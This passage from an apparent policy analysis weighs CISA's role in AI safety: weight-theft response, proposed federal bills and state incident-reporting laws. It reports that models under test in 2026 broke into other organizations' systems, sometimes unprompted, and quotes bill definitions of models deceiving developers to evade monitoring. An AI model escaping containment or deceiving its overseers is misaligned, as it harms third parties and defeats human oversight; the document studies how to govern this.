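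Andersen did not say whether any AI developers were among them. But he said if CISA talks to a port, it also needs to talk to the port's energy and telecommunications providers. If the port relied on an AI model to schedule its cranes, CISA would, by the same reasoning, need to talk to the model's developer too.

### Why advocates might prefer a defensive partner

Infrastructure operators share many of advocates' goals. They would be among the first victims of AI-assisted attacks, and many are putting AI into their own operations. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that this adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against its risks. A utility that lets a model adjust its pumps needs the model to follow instructions even when no attacker is involved. The utility therefore has its own reasons to demand evidence from the developer that it will, and as a paying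 customer it may be more likely to get that evidence than an advocacy group would.

CISA may also be less likely to treat AI safety as part of a contest for military advantage, because it has no weapons program to protect. CISA has reason to care about a model that is good at hacking only as a threat, whereas an agency that hacks also has reason to care about it as a possible weapon. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Advocates who took their concerns to his department would be arguing against its stated policy.

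This is an argument from incentives, like the one the President's Review Group made about secret software flaws. Nobody has tested whether working for a defensive agency changes how officials think about AI.

Critics can reply that CISA still belongs to the security state. It shares information with the FBI and intelligence agencies, and the notice establishing ANCHOR-CI invites law enforcement and intelligence officials to take part, as CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, found that guidance to CISA's staff uses terms familiar from military and intelligence planning, though this vocabulary matters less than who attends the meetings.

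The push to designate AI as critical infrastructure raises a similar concern. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for permission to exchange more information about Americans with federal law enforcement. Boguslaw links this lobbying to the campaign for designation, at a time of growing public mistrust of AI companies and data centers. Designation does not by itself authorize surveillance, but advocates who support it should say what information they do not want companies to share, especially about people who protest against data centers.

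Working with CISA could also narrow what policymakers mean by "safety". CISA's staff look for ways that someone could break into a system. By that standard, a model is safe if nobody can steal it or tamper with it, even if it deceives its users or pursues a task recklessly. Kelly and Maksimov distinguish safety, which they describe as building robust systems, from security against external threats, but most of what they ask of CISA concerns security.

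This narrowing has already begun elsewhere in the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described Trump's June order as a shift from public discussion of AI safety toward classified assessments of models' hacking ability. Avoiding CISA would not reverse that shift. Advocates can reduce the risk by prioritizing measures that also work against a misbehaving model, such as limits on AI agents, and by continuing to press other bodies for tests of how models behave.

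### A suspected theft of model weights

Suppose a developer's security team discovers that an intruder used an engineer's account, while the engineer was asleep, to copy several terabytes from the servers that hold the company's newest model. The team does not know whether the intruder took the full weights or still has access. CISA's incident reporting rule is not in force, so it does not oblige the company to tell CISA.

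| Step | What CISA can do | Does it need the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First call | Take the report and offer help | Yes: the developer chooses whether to call |
| 2. Notice to other agencies | Tell the FBI and other relevant agencies | No |
| 3. Examination | Study records and affected machines | Yes: the developer controls access |
| 4. Comparison | Check the intruder's methods against other cases and intelligence | No, once it has the details |
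| 5. Repair | Recommend how to shut the intruder out | Not to give advice, but the developer decides whether to follow it |
| 6. Search for other targets | Look on the public internet for systems with the same weakness | No, but other companies must let CISA into their private networks |
| 7. Warning to other firms | Describe the intruder's methods and the traces to look for | Generally yes, if the warning draws on the developer's details |

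Because the second step brings in the FBI, some companies may not call at all, or may hire a private firm first and lose several days.

At the third step, CISA's staff could help find out how the intruder got in, but they may know little about the specialized computers used to train AI models, so the developer's own engineers would have to do much of the work.

The warning is the most valuable step for everyone else and the easiest to delay. If the intruder came in through a flaw in common remote-access software, rival developers may have only hours to fix it. CISA would normally let the victim decide when to inform other companies. CISA could leave out the victim's name, but rivals might guess it because so few companies have weights worth such an operation. If the developer refused, CISA could still warn about the flaw using evidence from other sources, though finding that evidence might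 take longer.

CISA has no offensive mission, so it could not get stolen weights back. Even if the FBI seized one copy, nobody could be sure that it was the only one. Calling CISA would therefore mostly help the next target, even though the victim would bear most of the embarrassment.

Advocates could improve those odds by asking developers to decide before a theft whether CISA may share what it learns. A developer could use one of the cooperative agreements that the 2018 Act allows to let CISA pass on an intruder's methods within 24 hours, without naming the company. Joint exercises could test whether 24 hours is fast enough.

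## What can AI safety advocates not win through CISA?

CISA cannot make an AI developer test a model, delay a release, admit an inspector or pay for the harm its model causes. Congress has never given the agency those powers, and the leading AI bills would give new powers over developers to the Commerce Department instead.

Many advocates want such powers to exist somewhere. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards written by the government and compulsory, independent audits of advanced models (ARI, 2026). They called companies' recent voluntary commitments a step forward, but said these would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

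By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

### Six demands and the powers they need

| Demand | Power CISA lacks | Who has it or would get it |
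|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Licensing AI models | No federal body now; Commerce under MONITOR |
| Required safety tests | Ordering a company to have its models tested | No federal body now; Commerce under all three bills |
| Limits on capability growth | Restricting what a company develops | No federal body now; Commerce's testing center, CAISI, under SAFE AI |
| Access for inspectors | Entering a developer's offices and systems without consent | Police with a warrant in a criminal case; government evaluators under SAFE AI |
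| Reports of dangerous model behavior | Requiring reports of harm to others | Some states, for some incidents; Commerce under FRONTIER |
| Liability | Awarding damages or changing who can sue | Courts, Congress and state legislatures |

The White House already uses an informal kind of approval. In mid-2026, OpenAI limited a launch to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress described this as formalizing government approval for public release. No licensing law required OpenAI to comply, and Trump's June order gives officials no basis for creating such a requirement. The government has no legal deadline to answer a developer in this position, and the developer has no clear way to appeal. Under MONITOR, approval would become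 a legal condition of release.

CISA jointly leads the government's classified tests of models' hacking ability, but developers decide whether to submit a model. The tests don't cover other dangers, such as a model that deceives its developer. Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organizations instead.

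Whoever tests the models will need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warned that a similar proposal would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It also said that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might test their models faster and more independently than a private testing industry built from scratch.

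Limits on capability growth are furthest from CISA's work, which concerns attacks on computers and infrastructure. SAFE AI would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and his coauthors think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

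In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking would not restrict that work, but a regulator would need the measurements to enforce a limit on it. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, but a company could still make faster progress by finding better training methods.

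CISA has no program for inspecting AI developers, though Congress could create one modeled on CFATS. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, backed independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation was needed to make every company accept them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Congress has passed no law requiring this, so a company that missed the deadline might face little more than the administration's anger.

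The task force also wants developers to report dangerous behavior. Its leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build the reporting system, which should warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

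The task force's first case shows why advocates want reports on more than cyberattacks. An Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. If the model filled in a form that anyone can use, nobody's computer security failed, so the event would probably fall outside CIRCIA even if the developer had to report harm done to others.

CISA also has no authority over who pays for damage. Courts decide that under existing law, which legislatures can change. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

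Liability has been politically difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less after the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology believes liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. But lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as severe harm and how much to protect companies that followed the rules.

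### When models under test broke into real systems

During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers hacked into other organizations' systems. In one case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI software. In many of the cases, nobody had asked the model to break into anything. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the House Oversight Committee held a hearing about these incidents on December 2.

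Suppose a model under test gets into the servers of a company that runs payroll for hospitals, and the developer finds out the next day.

| Action | Could CISA do it? | Who else could? |
|---|---|---|
| Help the payroll company remove the intruder | Yes, if the company asks | A private security firm |
| Warn others that have the same weakness | Yes | The software's maker |
| Make civilian federal agencies fix the weakness | Yes, by directive | Each agency's own head |
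| Halt the developer's other tests | No | A court; the commerce secretary, if Congress grants emergency powers |
| Demand the developer's records of the test | No | Prosecutors in a criminal case; the victim in a lawsuit |
| Order safer test arrangements | No | A court; a Commerce regulator, if Congress creates one |
| Punish the developer or compensate the victim | No | Courts |

In helping the payroll company, CISA would see only the victim's side of the incident. The developer has the model's instructions, the record of what the model did at each step, and any evidence that staff noticed the problem and let the test continue. Without those records, CISA might help the company recover and still not know whether the same thing could happen to another company.

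The cause of the incidents affects what a useful rule would look like. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the committee that the incidents resulted from human decisions, since "people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a program safely. Chilson and METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, have said that companies deliberately lowered their safeguards for the tests.

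Developers can have a good reason to lower a model's safeguards during tests. Testing a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how well it could attack if a thief removed its safeguards, so forbidding developers to lower them could make the tests less informative. A containment rule, such as one requiring the developer to confirm that the model cannot reach the internet, would interfere less with testing. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add containment language to FRONTIER (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). CISA could recommend the same precautions today, but developers could ignore them.

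Criminal law may not reach these cases either. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires an intent to access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that intent in an engineer who started a test and left it running. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law so that developers are criminally liable for their agents' hacks, Johnson reported.

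The victim could still sue for negligence, and Chilson argued that the law can require operators to take reasonable care. He also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive claims about AI products. The commission could investigate a developer that promised secure testing but did not provide it, which CISA has no power to do.

### Three bills that rely on the Commerce Department

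All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they require.

| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats; Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
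| Main distinction | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards, growth limits and liability |

Hashim and his coauthors consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. Its sponsors also plan civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill's biggest weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators might not begin work until September 2028. Bills also expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

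CISA has no visible part in this design. SAFE AI gives its powers to CAISI and the commerce secretary, according to the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, which does not mention CISA. The definitions and rulemaking section of an earlier version of FRONTIER, from July, give the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and never name CISA (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verification organizations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

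That doesn't prevent Commerce from consulting CISA, and the two would need to talk. The July text defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

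A theft of weights could also be reportable to CISA under CIRCIA, so a developer might have to file two reports about the same theft. The other three kinds mostly fall outside CIRCIA's proposed definition. A model that broke out of a test might count as a loss of control, but the bill's list of definitions does not cover that phrase. A developer could argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped the test at any time.

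The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers would have to reduce such risks until a model's expected benefits outweighed them. A very profitable model might therefore be allowed more risk than many advocates would accept.

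The July version also covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if a developer found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power.

State law was another point of dispute. As it stood in July, FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, though it included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. The signers of the September letter had asked lawmakers not to override them,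 though something else may have changed lawmakers' minds.

### What California and New York require

While Congress debates, states have passed the main American laws written for frontier developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models.

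Under SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

These laws may still leave many testing incidents unreported. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts them with a June federal draft under which an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. If a model enters the payroll company's servers and leaves without damaging anything, the developer might not have to report it under state law. The state definitions do cover models that use deception to evade their developer's controls, which the June draft left out.

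California is still working out how to apply its law. Ziosi and her coauthors at the Carnegie Endowment expect the state's choices to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). Advocates who want reports of dangerous behavior may get them sooner by pressing California to interpret the law's definitions broadly than by waiting for Congress.

### Where should the authority sit?

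Congress could give CISA binding authority over AI security. The agency could build on its experience inspecting private facilities and writing a national reporting rule, and on its relationships with the utilities and hospitals that AI-assisted attacks would hit. The chemical program suggests that companies can accept CISA as a regulator and still talk to it frankly. Legal authority would also make it harder for a president to bypass CISA, as Trump did when he gave the software flaw clearinghouse to Treasury.

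CISA is poorly placed to regulate all of AI safety. It is short of staff and has no confirmed director. Its people know how intruders get into computers, which helps with protecting model weights but much less with judging whether a model is deceiving its developer. It would make more sense for Congress to let CISA set minimum security standards for model weights and require developers to tell it when their models break into other people's systems. CISA would then receive the information it needs to warn victims, and other specialists could test how models behave.

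A separate regulator could handle the rest, while CISA remains a voluntary helper. The three bills would do roughly this. The best argument for separating the two roles is that a company in trouble could call CISA without calling the body that may punish it. Commerce could also build on CAISI.

That advantage depends on what information the agencies share. If CISA passes everything it learns to Commerce, a developer's lawyers will treat the two as one. Congress would need to limit how such information is used, and the limits in CIRCIA already have gaps. The new office would also need staff and money. The July version of FRONTIER gave the under secretary 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing verification organizations, which is very little time for an office that did not yet exist. Commerce also has conflicting interests, because it exists largely to promote American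 business.

Supporters of a purely voluntary approach have a serious point about speed. Rep. Eric Burlison asked at the December hearing how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. CIRCIA supports his concern, since companies still don't have to report under it more than four years after Congress passed it. A voluntary arrangement can change in a week. OpenAI limited its launch without a new law, and AI company leaders signed an accord on advanced AI with Trump in September.

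Trump has called that accord "morally binding", but a company that signs it can break it without legal penalty, and it doesn't apply to companies that won't sign. The testing incidents happened while developers were largely free to decide how to contain their models, and some of the harm fell on third parties. Like a water utility weighing a repair, a developer may spend too little on containment if others bear the harm when it fails.

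Congress can also move faster than Burlison suggested, at least at first. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that FRONTIER's sponsors turned a discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks. But more than four months after its introduction, the bill had not become law.

The best case is for a separate regulator to handle the six demands, because most of them concern testing and model behavior, where CISA has little expertise. That case is weaker for thefts of model weights and break-ins by models. Reports of either should reach CISA at once, whoever regulates the developer, because CISA warns other potential victims.

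### Does cooperating with CISA let companies claim that oversight exists?

Some advocates may worry that companies will cite their work with CISA to avoid regulation. A developer could attend CISA's exercises, follow its advice on passwords and tell Congress that a federal agency already oversees its security. Lawmakers might then see less need for rules, even though CISA had not examined whether the company's models were safe.

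Some evidence supports this worry. CISA did not verify whether companies kept its Secure by Design pledge, so customers could easily have overestimated what a signature meant. The risk is greater with the secret White House framework for testing models, which CISA helps lead, because outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is.

So far, though, cooperation does not seem to have stopped lawmakers from proposing rules. All three December bills came after the White House announced its voluntary framework and company leaders signed the accord. According to Johnson's account of the December hearing, opponents of new rules mainly argued that the government should enforce existing laws. The account does not mention anyone citing companies' cooperation with CISA. One hearing is limited evidence, and companies may cite their cooperation in private. No one can know whether Congress would have acted sooner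 without the voluntary programs.

Supporters of cooperation reply that voluntary standards often become mandatory. TSA turned its voluntary pipeline guidelines into requirements after the Colonial Pipeline attack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that AI developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, which several companies had already done voluntarily.

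The July text of FRONTIER would give CISA no power, but CISA could still influence how developers comply with it. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry" practices and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. If CISA had published good guidance on protecting weights, developers would have reason to use it, and auditors would have something specific to check them against.

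But these are the voluntary standards that became rules, and nobody seems to have counted those that didn't. Secure by Design, for example, has not become a rule so far. A weak standard can also become law. If developers persuade CISA to recommend only measures they already use, and Congress copies the recommendation, the new rule will change little and make further demands easier to dismiss.

Advocates can guard against both problems by asking CISA to write guidance precise enough for an auditor to check and to state what it has not reviewed. CISA might state, for example, that it had examined how a company stores its model weights but had not tested any of its models. That would make it harder for the company to present a security review as evidence that its models are safe.
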